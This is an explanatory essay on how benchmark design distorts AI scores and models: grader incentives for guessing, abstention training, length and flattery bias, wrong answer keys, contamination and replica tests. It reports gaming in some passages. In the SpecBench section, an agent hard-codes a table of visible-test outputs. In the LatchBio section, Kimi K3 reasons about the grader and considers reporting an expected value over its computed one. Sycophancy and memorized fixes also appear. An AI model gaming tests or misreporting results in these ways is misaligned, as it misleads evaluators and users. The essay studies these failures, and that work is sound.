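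Kalai and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that pretraining alone makes models hallucinate about facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use benchmarks to explain why models still hallucinate after post-training.

### Training models to guess

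Several experiments have changed the reward while keeping the model and the questions the same. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and tested them on other questions from the same set. Before training, the prompt invited the models to abstain when unsure.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right, abstained, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right, abstained, wrong |
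|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7, 6.0, 55.3 | 23.0, 32.5, 44.5 |
| Example answers | 40.0, 0, 60.0 | 30.1, 0, 69.9 |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3, 0, 43.7 | 37.0, 0, 63.0 |
| Reward of 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9, 53.6, 11.5 | 11.9, 83.0, 5.1 |

Both ordinary methods eliminated abstention. The example answers did so by the first route from benchmark to model, since every example had an answer, and the right-or-wrong reward did so by the second. Despite the extra guessing, Llama's error rate fell, because the training also taught it to answer many more questions correctly, while Qwen's rose by almost 19 points.

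For each question, the training method samples a group of attempts and makes those with an above-average reward more likely. A right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. If some attempts are right, an abstention is therefore below average, and training makes it rarer. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes. So a right-or-wrong reward can discourage abstaining but never encourage it. The three-way reward scores an abstention above a wrong answer, so when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training makes abstaining more likely.

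That push can be too strong. Early in training, a model's attempts at a hard question often contain only errors and abstentions, and it may learn to abstain on everything before it learns to answer. Once it always abstains, the rewards are equal again and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the case for penalizing errors. The last row of the table shows a milder version. Both models were less accurate than before training, so a team that chose between recipes by accuracy would have discarded the one with by far the fewest errors.

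In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) got similar results on four sets of factual questions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B on average answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, and abstained on about 15%. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% incorrectly, and never abstained. After training with a three-way reward, it answered 31.0% correctly and 20.5% incorrectly, and abstained on almost half. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and the error rate by 42.8.

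The choice of questions matters as well as the reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used rewards to train four models on competition mathematics, where every problem has an answer. The models were then tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, and they refused at most 16% of any set and mostly close to none. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked a necessary fact or were otherwise impossible, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, three of the models refused between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions, even factual ones unrelated to mathematics. The fourth and smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on the mathematics sets. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points, though by as much as ten on one small set. Training on a benchmark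 with only answerable questions can therefore teach a model to guess, even if the grader would accept a justified refusal.

The causal claim is well supported for models of this size when the biased grader supplies the reward. It is harder to tell how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue for the selection route, in which developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, but no experiment has changed a company's benchmarks and measured the effect on its models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, so developers can resist the incentive when they want to.

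### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which would let one benchmark test both guessing and abstaining. The four commercial models they tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

A rise in abstention may also have little to do with the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than a point, when it should have increased it. The rise to 91% was evidently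 a response to the suggested phrase rather than to the threshold.

Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On Moon's measure of responsiveness, where 1 means applying the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that larger models' stated confidence stayed stable and fairly informative as penalties rose, but that the models failed to abstain accordingly and lost many points they could have kept. When given no threshold, however, GPT-4o did act on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it abstained more often the less confident it was, and was equally likely to answer or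 abstain at about 77% confidence.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier attempts to train models to follow a stated threshold failed. The standard method takes the rewards for a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are right and half wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect on training in such a group. It has an effect only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions, and those are rare.

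He and colleagues left out the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, they also multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This keeps the largest penalties from outweighing the rest and doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to use the threshold, though its accuracy was still well below the required 90%.

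Another option is to have a program outside the model decide whether to give an answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to report its confidence, and a program withholds any answer below the threshold. This depends on the confidence figures staying accurate on new material. When Moon adjusted such figures on one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

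A model could follow a benchmark's stated confidence threshold perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation, because users rarely give one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that leaves the threshold out is closer to normal use, but its designers then have to decide how bad an error is.

### Length, flattery and a model's own style

When people or language models grade open-ended answers, their preferences affect the score. The preference that researchers have measured best is for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, and it won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

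Their correction fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then predicts what the judge would have chosen had the lengths been equal. This narrowed the range from about 41 percentage points to about 10, between 41.9% and 51.6%. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and such corrections cannot easily distinguish this from padding. They also don't remove the effect of preferences left out of the statistical model, such as one for a confident tone.

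There is experimental evidence that a reward can pass a length bias on to models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. The models learned to write longer answers, and their ratings from a language-model judge rose by most of the amount achieved with a reward based on human preferences. The fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues with Chatbot Arena data doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the model may also have learned about typical requests.

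People also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which participants rated replies that took their side in a personal conflict as higher in quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that its pre-release tests with users had looked good. This is a plausible case of a grader's bias passing into a widely used model, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

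Language models tend to prefer their own writing too. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models gave their own summaries higher marks than people thought they deserved. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing better made the preference stronger, which is evidence that self-recognition contributes to the bias. The experiment does not establish that models trained with such a grader come to write like it, although one would expect them to.

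Having objectively correct answers only partly protects a benchmark from bias. Many mathematics benchmarks use a language model to decide whether two expressions are equivalent, and Kalai and colleagues note that these models sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

### Passing the visible tests

The tests in programming benchmarks cover only some of what the user wants, even though their pass-or-fail results seem to leave less room for taste. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between passing the tests and meeting the full specification, using 30 large tasks that range from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. An AI agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and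 grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Claude Code, for example, had a gap of 43 to 48 points under each of three ways of searching for a solution. Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

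In one run, the agent Codex was asked to build a C compiler and first wrote a genuine one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs and printed them. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because of its higher visible score. This supports the selection route experimentally, though the procedure was choosing between programs rather than models.

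Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately and failed together. One database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", meaning that the agent served the tests instead of the user, but that seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on the hidden tests. Weaker models have larger gaps, which fits limited skill at least as well as it fits reward hacking.

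The researchers' attempt to close the gap also suggests that it has more than one cause. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do that work but the original visible tests had not required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. SpecBench did not train any models, so it cannot show whether training on similar tests made the agents behave this way.

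### Reasoning about a grader that isn't there

A model trained heavily with rewards might learn to think about graders in general. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* (July 2026), by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, examined 2,544 attempts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at biology tasks. K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them, for instance with guesses about what the grader would check or how the question was written. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

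LatchBio then compared two versions of a set of biosecurity tasks. One asked for an answer in a file whose name made the evaluation obvious, and the other removed all mention of evaluation and grading. K3 showed signs of thinking about an evaluation in 26% of attempts with the obvious file name and 29% without any mention, so the habit did not depend on an explicit cue.

In some cases it affected the work. On one task, K3 calculated that one DNA pattern had the top score, 17.49, but considered reporting 17.45, the score of a different pattern that it thought the task's designer had in mind. On another, it planned to try several methods of analysis to see which one reproduced a list of genes given in the question, which for a scientist would mean fitting the method to the expected result.

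The counts are rough because they come from a keyword search. LatchBio treats them as a minimum, because a model can think about a grader without using the listed words. But the search could overcount too, since the list includes phrases common in ordinary programming, such as "required fields" and "placeholder data". Models may also differ in how openly they write down thoughts about a grader. K3's suspicion was sometimes reasonable, since a request to help route dangerous sequences to a careless supplier, followed by an instruction to write "finished" in a file, does look like a test.

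When K3 mentioned the evaluation during LatchBio's benchmarks, it tended to score lower and used about four times as much text, perhaps partly because models speculate more when a task is hard. These benchmarks therefore do not seem to reward the behaviour, so if training caused it, the reward must have come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is reward training on tasks with automatic graders, especially since K3's successor has recalled rules from hidden tests. Testing this would require Moonshot, or somebody with similar resources, to train the same base model with and without those graders and count how often each version mentions a grader.

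## What do skewed questions and wrong answer keys do to scores and models?

A benchmark's questions and answer key can distort its scores even if the grader is unbiased. Wrong keys and faulty tests, whose effects are the best documented, lower the scores of models that answer correctly and shrink the differences between models. It is much less clear how much such faults have changed the models themselves.

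### Unrepresentative subject matter

Many popular benchmarks have more questions about men than about women, and more about North America and Western Europe than about other regions. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read 30 papers that introduced well-known tests of question answering and reading comprehension, and analysed 20 of the datasets. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender, occupation, religion or location of the people, places and events mentioned in the datasets.

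Benchmarks built from Wikipedia had large gender gaps. The two closest to gender balance, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, test common sense. CommonsenseQA named too few identifiable people for this comparison, so the researchers searched its questions for keywords and found 179 with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data. The United States made up 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 31% in StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The United Kingdom came second in both, with 9% and 15%.

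The findings on occupation are less reliable. In GSM8K and WinoGrande, the men's ten most common occupations included several in sport, while the women's tended to be in entertainment. But the people in school word problems are usually invented, and a program that links their names to Wikidata may well have matched them to unrelated celebrities.

Kraft and colleagues suspect that benchmarks are skewed partly because the people who write them are so alike. They could not test this because the papers give too little information about those people. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no demographic information, and none gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Only three of the 30 papers reported social bias in their own data.

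Whether a skew counts as bias depends on what the score is supposed to measure. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, so its emphasis on the United States partly reflects what people searched for in English. That emphasis may be reasonable in a test of an English-language search assistant, but it makes the score a poor measure of knowledge of the world.

A skew in the questions can change the ranking when models are better at some subjects than others. If a share w of the questions concerns the United States, a model's score is w times its accuracy on those questions plus (1 − w) times its accuracy on the rest. The example below uses invented numbers.

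| | Accuracy on US items | Accuracy on other items | Score if 80% of items are about the US | Score if 30% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 50 | 82 | 62 |
| Model Y | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The average also hides model X's weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an experiment in which Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found this effect when some subjects in a benchmark had far fewer items than others.

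In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tested whether cultural content changes model rankings. Annotators labelled 2,850 MMLU questions and judged that about 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. When the researchers scored models separately on the culturally sensitive and neutral questions, the rankings differed. Culture may not be the only reason, since the sensitive questions come more often from the humanities and social sciences, and models differ in how well they handle those subjects.

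Very little of this work shows that skewed benchmarks made models more biased. Kraft and colleagues tested no models, and *The Benchmark Trap* argues that skewed benchmarks reward biased outputs but doesn't measure whether they do. Some skewed questions could hardly make a model more biased. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what a man working hard on "his sculpture" was practising, and the answer would be the same for a woman. Geographic skew could more plausibly affect models, because a developer who chooses training text by its effect on BoolQ scores has more to gain from pages about the United States than from pages about Indonesia. Measuring this effect would require choosing training data once with a skewed benchmark and once with a balanced one, then comparing what the two models know about each region.

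### Accidental cues

Accidental cues that give away an answer, like those in multiple-choice options, are an old problem. Researchers documented them thoroughly in natural language inference, a task popular in the 2010s. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, paid workers saw the first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label.

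In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI and 53% on a similar benchmark, MultiNLI, whereas guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The workers had left traces of the label in their wording. For example, they often used a negative such as "nobody" or "no" to write a contradiction quickly.

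*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found that models trained on such data pick up shortcuts. It tested models trained on MultiNLI with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models usually labeled the first sentence as implying the second, apparently because the two share most of their words. Adding examples of this kind to the training data largely fixed the problem, which is good evidence that the original data had caused it. The evidence for an effect on models is stronger here than for social skew, but it concerns training on a benchmark's practice items, not selecting models by their scores on it.

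Other benchmarks with images or video have had the same weakness as MMMU Pro. Kraft and colleagues mention that during the development of OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, the answer to "What season is it?" was usually winter. A model could learn to give that answer without looking at the picture, so the developers balanced the answers to discourage this.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, recommend that designers check whether a model can answer their visual questions without the images. The designer splits the test items into several parts, trains a language model on the text of all but one part, and tests it on the text of the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every item a score for how predictable its answer is from text alone. The team found non-visual shortcuts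 in all four benchmarks they examined. When they removed the most predictable items from one of them, VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from video, the gap widened between models given the video and models not given it.

A successful classifier proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. A model that correctly identifies the season in a picture may have used the snow in the image instead of the shortcut. A more direct test is to remove the image and measure how much of the model's score remains.

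### Filtering out what a model can already answer

Developers often discard items that an existing model answers correctly, either to remove shortcuts or to make a test harder. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the developers kept machine-written wrong endings that fooled the models of the time. Filtering this way can produce a good benchmark, but it makes comparisons with the model used for filtering unfair.

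Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of candidate questions correctly and are both right or both wrong on 85% of them. The developer removes every question that A got right. A scores zero on the remaining 40%. Only B was right on 7.5% of the original questions, so it scores 7.5/40, or about 19%. B appears much better even though the two models are equally good. If their errors were independent, B would score 60%.

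The gap would shrink if A answered again, because some of its errors were due to chance. But models related to A will tend to share its remaining weaknesses, unlike a new model from a different developer. Filtering against several models spreads the disadvantage more evenly among them, but it still makes any model released later look better by comparison.

### How wrong keys limit a score

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's keys are wrong, that a model finds the true answer to a share a of all items, and that on the items with wrong keys it happens to give the listed answer with probability w. If the faulty items are as hard as the others, its expected score is

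(1 − e)a + ew.

When the answer is something like a large number, w is close to zero for a model that works the problem out honestly. Even a perfect model then scores only 1 − e, and differences between models shrink.

| True accuracy | Score with no wrong keys | With 10% wrong | With 43% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 85.5 | 54.2 |
| 80% | 80 | 72.0 | 45.6 |
| Gap | 15 | 13.5 | 8.6 |

Problems with wrong answer keys don't help compare two models, because both models fail them. With 43% of its keys wrong, a test of 290 problems can distinguish two models only about as well as 165 problems with correct keys could.

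A model that scores above the cap must have given some of the key's wrong answers. An obvious explanation is that it memorized the key, including the mistakes. But a model can also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the question, or guess the wrong answer that a multiple-choice key marks as correct. The estimated error rate could also be too high. Checking the faulty items individually is more informative than comparing the total with the cap. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong numbers, and those numbers have many digits and couldn't come from a natural mistake, it has almost certainly seen the key.

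Mistakes in a question can also provide reassuring evidence that models are solving it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a mistake in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as worded, so they had evidently solved it instead of repeating an answer meant for a different version.

A similar method can find wrong keys on multiple-choice tests. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. With those 63 errors, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98.8%. The true figure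 is probably lower, because the method relies on models disagreeing with the key and would miss a wrong key that they had memorized.

Wrong keys could also affect training if developers used them as rewards, but the damage may be smaller than expected. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching incorrect answers. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 with correct answers. The training seems to have drawn out abilities the model already had. Such rewards often failed with other model families, so the result doesn't show that bad keys are harmless in general.

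### FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath to test models on original mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. Problems this hard are also hard to check, and the first version contained a surprising number of errors.

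Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath in stages. It corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that by May 11, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. After human review, the final figure was 42% of the original 350, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports. In the new version, released on June 12, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed five problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4, leaving 338.

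Epoch AI also allows for the errors in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 59 benchmarks. It uses error rates of 43% for the old Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for the old Tier 4, and rescales each score so that the highest possible honest score counts as 100%. The effect is large, for example on the published first-version scores of Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 43% | 40% |
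| Highest honest score | 57% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, first version | 38% | 19% |
| The same score after rescaling | 67% | 32% |

According to the original figures, Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but it had probably solved most of the sound ones. If the repaired problems are about as hard as the rest, its score on a corrected version should be near 67%. This estimate assumes that it got no credit on faulty problems, and is too high if it did.

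Corrections can also change the gaps between models, particularly on a small test. Each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems was worth about 2 points. In one of the January cases, the grader had an error, and when Epoch AI regraded the answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other case, the problem was misstated. Epoch gave the corrected version to the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Those two had also solved the first problem, so the corrections could move them about 4 points further ahead of a model that solved neither.

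FrontierMath has also raised suspicions that OpenAI trained models on its problems, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Having access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Researchers could check by testing whether a model reproduces wrong answers from the benchmark's first version, as a model trained on those answers should sometimes do.

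### Auditing benchmarks at scale

Reviewing every question by hand is expensive, so researchers look for ways to flag the suspicious ones. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than those that do badly. If the strong models fail and the weak ones pass, the question may be ambiguous or its key wrong. A language model reviews the flagged questions first, and human experts then check them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions ranked most suspicious were flawed. The method is less suited to errors that affect all models equally, because when every model fails a question, the pattern does not show whether the key is wrong or the question is just hard.

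Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks in autumn 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the project on October 8 as a consistent source of information about benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported new verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Notably, the outside reviewers could not reach a verdict on four others because they did not have enough information. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common serious faults are, and Epoch did not pick them at random.

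### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model is given a real bug report or request from an open-source software project and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The human developers wrote these tests for their original fix, not to judge other solutions, so a model could solve the problem as described and still fail.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks meant to avoid this problem. OpenAI had hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks and discarded about 68% of those, mostly because the descriptions were too vague or the tests might reject valid solutions. The new benchmark quickly became a standard measure of progress in coding. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, says its scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales presentations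 and companies' plans for adopting AI.

OpenAI withdrew its support eighteen months later, on February 23, 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Many of the tests were also faulty despite the earlier review. Ganhotra distinguishes narrow tests, which require an unstated detail such as a function name from the original fix, from wide tests, which check for behaviour the task never mentions.

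OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model repeatedly failed. The website Useful Machines identifies the model as OpenAI's o3, while Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) names GPT-5.2. Both report that 59.4% of the tasks were faulty. The table uses Whale Alert's breakdown and assumes its categories do not overlap.

| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
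|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated function name | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for unrelated features | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a good model keeps failing are the most likely to be faulty. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by then, so there may have been almost no room left for real improvement. An audit of failures also cannot find tests that are too lenient. Repairing only these tasks would have favoured the model whose failures OpenAI used to choose them, just as using a model to filter a benchmark's questions puts that model at a disadvantage.

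Whale Alert reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini all reproduced exact fixes, which is evidence of recall. For a one-line fix this may be weak evidence, because there may be only one natural way to write it. An exact copy of a longer fix, with its arbitrary names and comments, is much harder to explain without training on the original. Narrow tests that require a name missing from the description would also favour a model that has seen the fix, because it could recall the name.

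A patch can also pass all the tests and still be unacceptable to the people who run the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted, and METR's estimate adjusts for this. The comparison still somewhat disadvantages the models, which could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would. Even so, it indicates that a score of 80% does not mean a model can finish 80% of such jobs to a maintainer's satisfaction.

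### SWE-bench Pro

Problems with the recommended replacement, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, emerged within five months. Pro draws on more varied software, including projects whose restrictive licences are meant to discourage developers from training on their code. According to Whale Alert, models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on Pro's public tasks. Recall alone cannot explain the drop, because Pro's tasks are also harder.

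The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation. For the estimate, AI agents supervised by people searched for faults, and five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task.

These two numbers cannot both be right if broken tasks are impossible to pass. Of the 731 tasks in the public set, about 219 would be broken and 512 sound. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587, so even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed about 75 broken ones, or a third of them. Some broken tasks may have tests that are too lenient, or that demand a detail a good programmer could guess. Memorization is the more worrying explanation. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5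 included a note beside the model's score on Pro that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it similarly said that its checks for memorization had flagged some problems in both Verified and Pro.

Separate scores for the sound and broken tasks would help show whether a model relied on skill or remembered the fixes. A model that relied on skill should do much worse on the broken tasks, particularly those that depend on an unstated name, while one that remembered the fixes might do nearly as well on both. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its overall findings for the two benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot make this comparison from its audits.

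## How far do scores fall on new or altered questions?

Researchers can look for overfitting without seeing a model's training data, by changing the questions and testing the model again. The falls they have found range from nothing to 60% of the original score. But overfitting is only one of the things that can lower a score on new questions:

fall = lost inflation + extra difficulty + changes in marking + luck

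Comparing several models helps to separate score inflation from the added difficulty of new questions. If the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model, uninflated scores will fall about equally, and a score that falls much further was probably inflated. However, harder questions often lower weaker models' scores more, so a larger drop can also occur without inflation.

### Ways of changing the questions

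A replica is a new set of items that people write to the original benchmark's instructions. It keeps the subject, answer format and marking rule, but remembered answers no longer help. Its writers try to match the original difficulty but can misjudge it, as the ImageNet replicas showed. A replica also does not expose a skill that works only on this kind of item, such as the one Olmo 3 learned from MuSR's mysteries.

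Exams that people sit every year are a free source of new questions. The setters keep the same format and syllabus, and candidates' results show whether the new edition was harder for people. The mix of topics can still change in a way that affects models' scores more than people's. Each edition also becomes public once candidates have sat it, so its questions may be in the training data of any later model.

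Altering known items holds more constant than either of these methods, because researchers can compare each altered item with the original. The change may be as small as a new number or one extra instruction. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, an extra instruction gives a model another way to fail, and whoever alters a task may introduce a mistake into its tests.

### GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K

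In 2024 researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems designed to replicate the GSM8K test of school arithmetic. They wanted new problems because variants that change only the numbers cover a tiny part of the possible problems. Earlier work with such variants had suggested that the MATH benchmark was badly contaminated, even for leading models.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* how they put most of their effort into matching the difficulty of their new problems to GSM8K's. The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and wrote a new one that also took that number, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. After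 this check and a final audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 problems to even out the sizes, leaving 1,205.

GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, though the group was too small to reveal a slight difference in difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, also did about equally well on both tests, but they solve so few problems of either kind that this is weak evidence.

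The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a fall of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little. A consistent fall across a family of models is more convincing. Nearly every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. Some little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard also scored substantially lower. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models did about as well on both tests or only slightly worse on GSM1k, and several Claude models did slightly better on it.

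Models probably score lower on new or altered questions partly because they recall the original ones. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. But training on very similar problems could produce the same pattern, because it would also make the test's wording more predictable.

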